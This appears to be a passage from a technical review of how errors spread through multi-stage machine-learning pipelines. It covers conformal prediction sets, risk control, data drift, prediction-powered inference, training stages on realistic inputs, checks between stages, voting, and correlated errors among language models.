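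The paper also reports that the single threshold kept its coverage when the text changed from news to Twitter and Wikipedia, where coverage rose to 100%. With these scores, 100% coverage means the rule accepted every sentence from both new sources. The claim that PASC achieved its gains with sets no larger than Bonferroni's is also weak. The average set size matches the last stage's set size in every reported row, so it seems to leave out the first two stages.

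The method itself may still be a good one. Testing it properly would require scores based on the true tags, entries and types.

### Attack detection scored against true labels

Li did use true labels, in a pipeline that detects attacks on computer networks. A language model first sorts a traffic record into one of five categories, such as normal or denial of service, then identifies the attack as one of four variants. The second stage runs once for every category in the first stage's set, so the uncertainty passes from one stage to the next. Li calibrated each stage at 95%, for a joint target of 90%, with six open models on two datasets.

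Joint coverage averaged 92.7% and ranged from 89.4% to 96.2% across the 12 combinations. On one dataset, where the two stages' misses were almost unrelated, the average was 90.3%, as expected if each stage independently missed 5% of the time. On the other, the average was 95.2%, partly because the stages tended to miss on the same records. Pairing the first stage of one model with the second stage of another left this overlap almost unchanged, so it probably arose because some records are hard for every model.

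The sets averaged 0.96 labels at each stage. Nearly all contained one label or none, and the empty ones were misses. When Li replaced the first stage's set with its single most probable category, which has no coverage guarantee, joint coverage rose to 94.3%. The conformal threshold had therefore discarded some correct answers, because it is set to meet the target coverage rate, not to maximize accuracy. The test included only records from one attack category in each dataset, so these figures do not describe ordinary traffic.

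Li also measured how much data it takes to prove that overlapping misses keep a pipeline's joint miss rate below the Bonferroni limit of 10%, which assumes nothing about the overlap. With audits of 397 and 109 cases, the provable limit averaged 12.4%. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, it averaged 8.6%, but it was still 10% or higher for five of the 12 combinations. In an earlier version of the experiment, a fixed table converted each category into an attack technique, so a miss at the first stage always meant a miss at the second. The measured correlation between the stages' misses averaged 0.78 in that version, compared with 0.30 in the corrected one.

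### Retrieval and question answering

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies the Bonferroni correction to a pipeline that retrieves passages and then answers a question from them. The retriever returns a set of passages meant to include the most relevant one. For each passage, a language model writes 30 answers. The system groups answers with the same meaning and uses each group's share of the 30 as its confidence. The final set includes every answer whose confidence clears a threshold for at least one retrieved passage. If the miss rates for retrieval and answering add up to 10%, the final set contains a correct answer at least 90% of the time.

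In tests on four question datasets, coverage was close to or above the target. It often exceeded the target because the model sometimes answered correctly from an irrelevant passage, which is a form of recovery. The table shows the average number of different meanings in each answer set with GPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

| Questions | 50% target | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
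| BioASQ (biomedical) | 2.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Natural Questions | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| SQuAD | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.6 |

A set with ten different answers is hard to use, even if one of them is right. When asked who acted with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, the system returned five names, which included a correct answer (James Mason) but also Judy Garland herself. Tuning how the two stages split the error allowance made the sets about 16% smaller on average at the two highest targets.

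Li and colleagues kept only questions for which the relevant passage was among the top 20 and a correct answer was among the 30 samples. If a fifth of ordinary questions failed these conditions, coverage over all questions could be as low as 72%. They also used a lenient test of correctness, accepting any answer whose word-overlap score with the reference answer was above 0.3.

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separate finding evidence from judging it. They build one set of passages that support a claim and another of passages that contradict it. For the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date, one version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625, which supports the claim, and another gives 40,627, which contradicts it. With each set calibrated at 95%, both contained valid evidence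 for 92.1% of 1,196 claims, above the guaranteed minimum of 90%. The guarantee applies only if the evidence is among the retrieved passages, and it doesn't cover the system's verdict on the claim, which depends on how well the underlying model tells support from contradiction.

### Limits on losses other than misses

Coverage counts a case as either right or wrong, but a search engine that finds nine of ten relevant documents has mostly succeeded. *Conformal risk control* extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the sets grow. Developers choose the smallest sets for which

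(sum of the losses on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. With 99 calibration queries and a 10% target, the losses can total at most 9.

*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a search engine that first retrieves candidate documents and then ranks them. The retrieval loss is the share of relevant documents missed. The ranking loss gives more weight to missing the most relevant documents, and it includes documents that the retrieval stage missed. The table shows results on MSLR, a Microsoft dataset, with a target of at most 10% for each loss.

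| Method | Retrieval loss | Ranking loss | Documents in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same calibration data for both stages | 0.7% | 9.8% | 67.9 |
| Separate calibration data for each stage | 9.9% | 9.7% | 77.4 |
| Statistical tests of many settings | 0.03% | 7.7% | 70.3 |

With separate data, the retrieval stage used its full allowance, so the ranking stage could discard very little and the final sets were larger. Reusing the same data gave the smallest sets, but the guarantee for the ranking stage then holds only as the calibration data grows without limit. The ranking loss was 20.06%, against a target of 20%. Separate data can give an exact guarantee, but only if developers already know a retrieval setting loose enough for the ranking stage to succeed, and Xu and colleagues had to estimate that setting.

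*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact guarantee without splitting the data. The system first discards low-confidence detections, then enlarges the remaining boxes and gives each one a set of possible labels. The second step is calibrated with a slightly stricter filter than the one used on new images, to compensate for using the same data twice.

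On 2,500 test images with a total target of 10%, the best settings had measured losses between 8.3% and 10.0%. The sizes of the sets depended on how the researchers matched predicted objects to real ones. Matching by position made the boxes only 6% longer on each side, but the label sets averaged 44 labels. Matching by label reduced the average to about one label but made the boxes 15 times as long. A compromise made the boxes 40% longer and gave about nine labels. Relaxing the target to 20% reduced these figures to 4% and about one label.

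### When calibration data no longer match

All these guarantees require the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. Drift breaks it, because the new case's score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. Coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, but developers rarely know that distance.

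Coverage can fall to zero when the data change. Li calibrated the traffic classifier on one dataset and ran it on the other. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 sets contained the right category, even though the most probable category was right in up to 78% of cases. The models' top probabilities had been close to 100% on familiar data, so the thresholds were set very high. One threshold required a probability of 98.8%, but on the new data the correct category never got more than 86.6%. At least 96% of the sets were empty in every test, which is a clear warning that can be seen without true labels. This warning would not appear if a model gave high probabilities to wrong categories. When Jenkins and Cardei moved their system to another fact-checking dataset, coverage fell short of its target by up to 12.7 percentage points.

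An upstream stage can also break the guarantee even when the data do not drift. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) set a threshold that 90% of correct passages should pass. But they could calibrate it only on correct passages that the retriever had placed in its top ten. On ten of 13 datasets, at least one passage passed for 89% to 98% of the questions. On two sets of financial questions, where the retriever often missed the right passage, the figures were 75.8% and 61.4%. Removing the passages that failed then lowered the share of consistent answers from 59.7% to 49.5% on one of these datasets and from 65.3% to 49.7% on the other.

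Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee under covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the answers doesn't. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. Suppose three of the nine recordings, with scores of 0.26, 0.62 and 0.91, come from the street, and the share of street recordings has risen from a third to 60%. Each street recording should now count three times as much as an indoor one. For a new street recording, the total weight, including its own, is 6 + 9 + 3 = 18. The threshold must cover 80% of that, or 14.4. The scores up to 0.62 have a total weight of 12, so the threshold rises to 0.91 and the sets grow.

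Weighting works only if the weights are accurate and the old data include cases like the new ones. It does not help if the right answers have changed, or if a downstream stage was calibrated against the wrong kind of ground truth, as in Gong and colleagues' depth pipeline.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the data change, but it needs the true answer soon after each prediction. It adjusts the allowed miss rate after every case:

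α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of α = 0.10 and a step size of λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the allowed rate from 0.10 to 0.055, which widens the next set. Each success raises it by 0.005. Over *T* cases, the share of misses can exceed the target by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ). Here this is 19/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 cases but 19 points after 100.

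The method guarantees only a long-run average, so it may still miss many times in a row just after a change. Its sets can also become extremely wide, so *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the method to controllers that plan with a learned model of the world, caps their width. The cap comes from calibration runs, so the guarantee again requires new runs to be exchangeable with old ones. In a pipeline, adaptive joint coverage also requires knowing the correct output of every stage. This may be available within seconds, as when a car observes where a pedestrian went, or never, as when a search engine gets no confirmation of what a user said.

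### Correcting an average based on model-made labels

Many pipelines end in a statistic rather than a prediction. For example, a company may use a language model to label its chatbot's conversations and then report the share that solved the customer's problem. If the labels are biased, adding more of them makes the figure look more precise without removing the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of the same name that corrects the figure with a small set of true labels. The method gives valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without any assumptions about the model that made the labels.

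For an average, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula

estimate = (λ/U) Σ g_j + (1/L) Σ (Z_i − λ g_i)

The first sum runs over *U* cases that have only a model label *g*, and the second runs over *L* cases that also have a true label *Z*. With λ = 1, the estimate is the average model label plus the average error in the *L* cases. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls this correction the *rectifier*.

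Suppose the model marks 72% of 10,000 conversations as solved. People check 200 other conversations, chosen at random, and mark 124 of them (62%) as solved. The model marks 140 of these 200 (70%) as solved, because it wrongly accepts 20 and wrongly rejects 4. The rectifier is 62 − 70 = −8 points, so the corrected estimate is 72 − 8 = 64%.

| Labels used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 72% | ±0.9 points |
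| People only | 62% | ±6.7 points |
| Both | 64% | ±4.8 points |

The model-only interval is narrow because it doesn't account for the model's bias. The combined interval is as narrow as one from about 400 human labels alone. The gain depends on how closely the model's labels agree with human labels. If the two were unrelated, λ = 1 would give a wider interval than human labels alone. A smaller λ avoids this, and λ = 0 leaves the model out of the estimate. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. In this example the best value is about 0.78, which narrows the interval to ±4.5 points.

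The same calculation can estimate how often a pipeline fails, with a language model judging most runs and people checking a random sample. The sample must come from the same population as the other runs. If people check only conversations that customers complained about, the rectifier measures the model's errors only on those conversations. The rectifier also corrects the average but leaves individual labels unchanged, so a downstream model trained on the 10,000 labels still learns from the wrong ones. If the company switches to a new version of the labelling model, it needs new human checks, because the old rectifier measures the old version's bias.

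## Stopping errors before they spread

Prediction sets show how unreliable a pipeline is, but they don't make any stage more accurate. To reduce errors, builders can merge stages, train each stage on the inputs it will receive in use, check outputs at the interfaces, or run a stage several times and combine the outputs by voting.

### Removing the interface

Google's Speech-to-Retrieval model (S2R) searches directly from sound, using two neural networks. One turns a recording into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for a document. Variani and Riley trained both together on recordings paired with relevant documents, so that a recording's vector ends up close to those of the right documents. A standard recogniser's training treats "the" and "Scream" as equally important, but S2R's training rewards only what helps find the right document.

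S2R beat the older chain in Google's October 2025 comparison. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a chain can lose to transcription errors. On the same collection of spoken questions, passage search had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.619 with transcripts from the recogniser Whisper and 0.759 with true transcripts. A better recogniser cut the word error rate from 33% to 25% but raised the search score only to 0.641.

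The loss from using a speech recogniser's transcripts varies greatly by language and task. In *Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, Heigold, Variani and colleagues (2026) found that the transcripts lowered accuracy at identifying the purpose of a German request only from 0.84 to 0.83. The score for finding the answer to a Malayalam question in text written in another language fell from 0.54 to 0.12.

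Removing the transcript does not always help. Allauzen and colleagues gave language models either the sound itself or a transcript:

| Task | Model | Sound | Recogniser's transcript | True transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a request's purpose | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.752 | 0.776 | 0.805 |
| Identifying a request's purpose | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.836 |
| Identifying a request's purpose | GPT-4o mini | 0.598 | 0.651 | 0.689 |
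| Answering from a passage | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.581 |
| Answering from a passage | GPT-4o mini | 0.484 | 0.518 | 0.562 |
| Ranking passages | GPT-4o mini | 0.609 | 0.608 | 0.689 |

Using the sound directly did better than using the recogniser's transcript in only two of the six rows, and in one of those by just 0.001. These are small models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the last row is not a pure test because a transcript-based search had already chosen the passages to rank. Training may explain the difference from S2R, which learned from recordings paired with the right documents. These general-purpose models had no special training for the tasks.

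Builders can also train stages together and keep them separate in use. *Joint Structured Models for Extraction from Overlapping Sources* (2010) tested this on software that extracts records from several sources with overlapping content. Separate models scored 83.7% on F1 (a combined measure of missed and false extractions), and joint training raised this to 87.9%. Labelling one source at a time and passing the labels to the next did worse than separate models, because early mistakes spread to every later source. Training the models separately and making them agree only during use added just 0.3 points.

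A model that merges speech recognition and search produces no transcript. Its builders can't look in a transcript and see "screen", or substitute a correct transcript to find out whether recognition or search failed. They also have no transcript to reuse in other products, such as captions and dictation. Training the merged model requires recordings paired with the right documents, whereas a chain can learn speech from one collection and search from another. A company could run a separate recogniser to keep transcripts in its logs, but they would not explain what the merged model did.

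S2R also still passes results from one stage to another. It uses vectors to produce a list of candidate pages, and a separate ranking system orders them by combining the similarity scores with hundreds of other signals. An error in the list can therefore spread to the ranking.

### Training on the inputs a stage will receive

If the stages have to stay separate, their builders can at least train each one on realistic inputs. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues developed for imitation learning, does this for a model whose own actions determine what it encounters next:

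1. An expert performs the task, and a first model learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The model performs the task itself, mistakes included, and the software records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new model trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the builder keeps the model that does best in validation.

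In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions, chosen at random. Otherwise a poor first model may fill the dataset with situations that a better model would never encounter.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. A model trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, a model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data did not show how to get free.

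DAgger guarantees that after roughly as many rounds as a run has steps, at least one of the models it has trained makes few mistakes in the situations that model itself causes. Its error there is close to that of the best single model for all the collected data, so DAgger can't help if no available model can copy the expert in those situations. When the expert can also recover quickly from a mistake, errors don't grow with the square of a run's length.

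The method's main drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. One lap produced about 1,000 images, so 15 rounds required the expert to make about 15,000 steering decisions. The method also lets the model steer before it is fully trained. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but training a real car this way would require a simulator or a safety driver.

Labels take much less work to get when the right output doesn't depend on what the earlier stages did. Ross and colleagues also tested a program that reads handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as an input. The correct word is already recorded, so no expert has to judge new situations. The program got 82% of letters right without the previous letter, 83.6% when trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger.

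In a pipeline without loops, the builder needs only one pass, training the first stage, running it, training the second on its outputs, and so on. However, a stage usually does better on its own training examples than on new ones. If a speech recogniser gets 1% of its training recordings wrong but 8% of new ones (invented figures), a search engine trained on transcripts of the training recordings will have few examples of the errors it has to handle.

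The usual remedy is to divide the training data into ten parts and transcribe each part with a recogniser trained on the other nine. The search engine then learns from transcripts of recordings that were new to the recogniser. This takes ten extra training runs, and each temporary recogniser may be slightly worse than the final one because it learns from less data.

Training on more realistic inputs doesn't always help. *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction* (2020) applied this ten-part procedure to a pipeline that finds names in text and then the relations between them. The procedure didn't significantly improve on training with correct names, possibly because the predicted names made the training data noisier. If the first stage misses a name, the second can't find that name's relations, however it was trained. The pedestrian forecasters described earlier did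 benefit from training on their tracker's output.

### Checks between stages

A check between stages can block an output, send it to a person or trigger another attempt. Its value depends on the share of wrong outputs it flags (the *detection rate*) and the share of correct outputs it flags (the *false-alarm rate*).

Take a stage that is right 95% of the time, with a check that has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and the check flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 right ones. The remaining 865 outputs include only 10 errors, or 1.2%. With five such stages in a row and independent errors, the result depends heavily on what happens after an alarm:

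| Response to an alarm | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Stop the query | 46% | 3% | 52% |
| Run the stage again until it passes | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Stopping the pipeline when a stage fails its check removes most of the wrong answers, but also two fifths of the right ones. Rerunning the stage works much better and needs only 16% more runs, provided each attempt has a fresh chance of being right. If a stage makes the same mistake every time, its output will either pass the check with the mistake or fail on every attempt.

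False alarms matter more as the stages improve. If the stage made only 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, the same check would catch 4 of them and raise almost 100 false alarms. Engineers who see about 25 false alarms for each real error may stop looking at the alarms, as some engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues had done.

A check with many false alarms can still be worthwhile if retrying is cheap. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve a puzzle one move per call. Their software discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, then asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. About 90% of the long answers were therefore right, but asking a small model again cost little.

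Discarding long answers hardly changed the overall error rate, because they were so rare. It did more to reduce how often the first two answers to the same question were both wrong. An alternative program that repaired badly formatted answers left more of these double errors, because bad formatting was often a sign of confused reasoning. Software that repairs outputs to keep a pipeline running may therefore pass on mistakes it could have caught.

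### When a missing output is better than a wrong one

A stage can also check itself and leave its output blank when its confidence is low, which is called *abstention*. *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (Shimoji, 2026) provides figures for judging when abstention helps. Shimoji's pipeline annotates speech in Irabu, a Ryukyuan language of southern Japan. One stage tags each unit of meaning with its part of speech, and the next uses the tags to assign grammatical labels.

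Correct tags raised label accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no tags. Tags from the automatic tagger, which was right 88% of the time, brought no gain because a wrong tag reduced the next stage's accuracy more than a missing one did.

If correct tags add 4.4 points and the gain disappears when 12% are wrong, the loss from a wrong tag must be about seven times the gain from a right one (0.88/0.12). At that ratio, a tagger that is 92% accurate should add 1.5 points, and one that is 96% accurate should add 2.9. Shimoji measured gains of 1.6 and 3.2 points at these accuracies by adding errors to correct tags.

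On these figures, the tagger should pass on a tag only if the tag is more than 88% likely to be right. This requires the tagger's confidence to be calibrated and the next stage to be trained to handle missing tags. The threshold also depends on the task, and the test covered only one language, with only about 47 minutes of annotated speech for training.

### Validation, drift alarms and staged release

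Other checks cover whole batches of data or new versions of a model. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, analysed 3,000 pipelines that ran at Google over four months. Such pipelines can validate incoming data, stopping the later steps if they find errors, and test a new model before release. Only one in four retrainings led to a deployment, but a model may go unused without being faulty, either because it is no better than the old one or because the system limits how often models can change.

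Training a model uses computing time even if the model is then rejected. Xin and colleagues trained a model to predict which retraining runs would not lead to a deployment, and found that skipping those runs could save up to half of the wasted computation without reducing how often pipelines deployed new models.

A *drift alarm* compares a stage's recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier reference period. It doesn't require correct answers, so it can react quickly, but it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A recogniser that starts to capitalise titles would set it off whether or not the search results got worse. False alarms also add up. If a team tracks 200 quantities and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the team will get two a day on average.

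In a *staged release*, a new version first handles a small share of the traffic. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day and an update raises its failure rate from 2% to 3%. If people need two days to review the answers, a full release would cause 2,000 extra failures, while a release to 1% of users would cause 20. But reliably detecting the increase takes about 3,800 requests in each group, and the smaller group, with only 1,000 requests a day, would need about four days to reach that number. The pipelines in Xin and colleagues' study retrained about seven times a day on average, far too often to give every model a four-day trial.

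If the new version fails, the team can *roll back* to the old one. In a pipeline this may mean restoring several stages at once, because a downstream model that has since been trained on the new outputs would no longer be suited to the old ones. A rollback does not remove the data that the faulty version wrote to databases, logs and training sets.

### Repeating a step and voting

A chain of 1,000 steps that are each 99% accurate succeeds with a probability of 0.99^1000, or 0.00004. If three independent attempts at each step decide by majority, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong. With an error rate of e = 0.01, the probability of that is

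3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.000298

and the whole chain succeeds with probability (1 − 0.000298)^1000, or about 0.74.

Meyerson and colleagues used a more efficient rule, which keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

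The next table applies these rules to the 1,000-step chain. The last column assumes that voters share a tenth of their errors, so all of them fail on one step in 1,000. The average number of votes assumes that voting stops once the result is certain.

| Rule at each step | Average votes per step | Chance of success, independent errors | Chance of success, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
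| One attempt | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Majority of three | 2.02 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Lead of two | 2.04 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Lead of three | 3.06 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

Voting on each step until one answer leads by two works better than taking a majority of three, and it takes almost the same amount of computation because it adds votes only when the first two disagree. If the voters share the same error on 0.1% of steps, no number of votes can raise the chance of getting 1,000 steps right above 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

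Ferreira tested debate, a shared message board and having each model revise the previous one's answer, using small models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. None of these methods beat a simple vote that used the same amount of compute. Ferreira also found that voting on open-ended questions can do better than predicted by a calculation that treats answers only as right or wrong, because wrong answers tend to differ and split the vote.

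### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, made all of them correctly with a required lead of three votes.

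Longer tasks needed a larger lead. If each vote had an error rate of 0.2% (an illustrative figure), a lead of two would give only a 1.5% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would give 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

Splitting the work into small steps matters because whole answers have to match, and two calls that each produced many moves would rarely agree on all of them. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at 99% accuracy per move, the total cost with 100-move calls is about 2.7 times the total with single-move calls. With 1,000-move calls, it is about 23,000 times as high.

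The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Each call needed only the rules, the last move and the current position, so the model never saw a growing record of earlier mistakes that could mislead it. The researchers supplied a strategy that left one right move at every step, and software could compare two answers exactly. The error rate also stayed about the same as they added disks. Because they already knew the right moves, they could measure that rate on a sample and choose the cheapest suitable model before the full run. An ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, so the result shows that a model can follow a plan very reliably but doesn't show whether it can make one.

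The errors rarely coincided. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong both times. One step in the full run was an exception and needed 18 votes. Two of the wrong answers for that step treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one and chose the same illegal move, but they gave different resulting positions, so they did not count as votes for the same answer.

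In a smaller test on multiplication, the agents also decided how to split up the problem. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and reached the 95% target with six-digit numbers.

### Voters that make the same mistakes

Voting helps much less when some questions are hard for every voter. In the earlier example, each voter would be right 95% of the time overall but only half the time on the obscure 10% of voice queries. Three voters with independent errors would reach 99.3% by majority vote. Here, though, the majority is also right only half the time on the obscure queries, so accuracy stays at 95% however many voters there are.

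Copies of one model can share most of their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation ρ between two copies' errors averaged 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which is only about 1.4 for these ten. The group was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

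The contrast with the Towers of Hanoi probably arises because the errors are of different kinds. A model that has all the information it needs but occasionally makes a mistake is likely to get the answer right on the next try, but if it lacks the knowledge to answer a question, all its copies lack it too.

Using different models to catch errors helps less when they make the same mistakes, and they often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate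 models, even from different companies.

A language model is a weaker check on another model when the two make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But it measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. The figures therefore overstate how much the models' judgement overlaps.

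Commercial services showed the same pattern before large language models became common. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 11 datasets, with three services for each. The table shows four of the datasets, and its third column is the product of the three services' error rates.

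| Dataset | Error rates | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |

No vote among the three services could bring the error rate below the figure in the last column, and updates did little to lower that limit. When one service improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases the other two had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. Amazon's update fixed 78 cases in WAIMAI that all three services had failed, but created 78 new cases that all three failed.

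*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on what their agreement is compared with. Models can fail together because some questions are harder, as in the voice-query example. Toups and colleagues deliberately did not correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another. A majority of wrong answers wins a vote whatever the cause, but the cause affects which remedy will work. A model with different training may help if the errors come from shared training data, but probably not if the recording is too noisy for anyone to understand.

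Voting also can't correct a mistake in the voters' input. If the recogniser outputs "screen painting", ten different search engines will all return pages about painting screens. Either the vote must be among recognisers that process the recording, or the later voters also need the recording, just as the later stages of the arithmetic pipeline needed the original problem.
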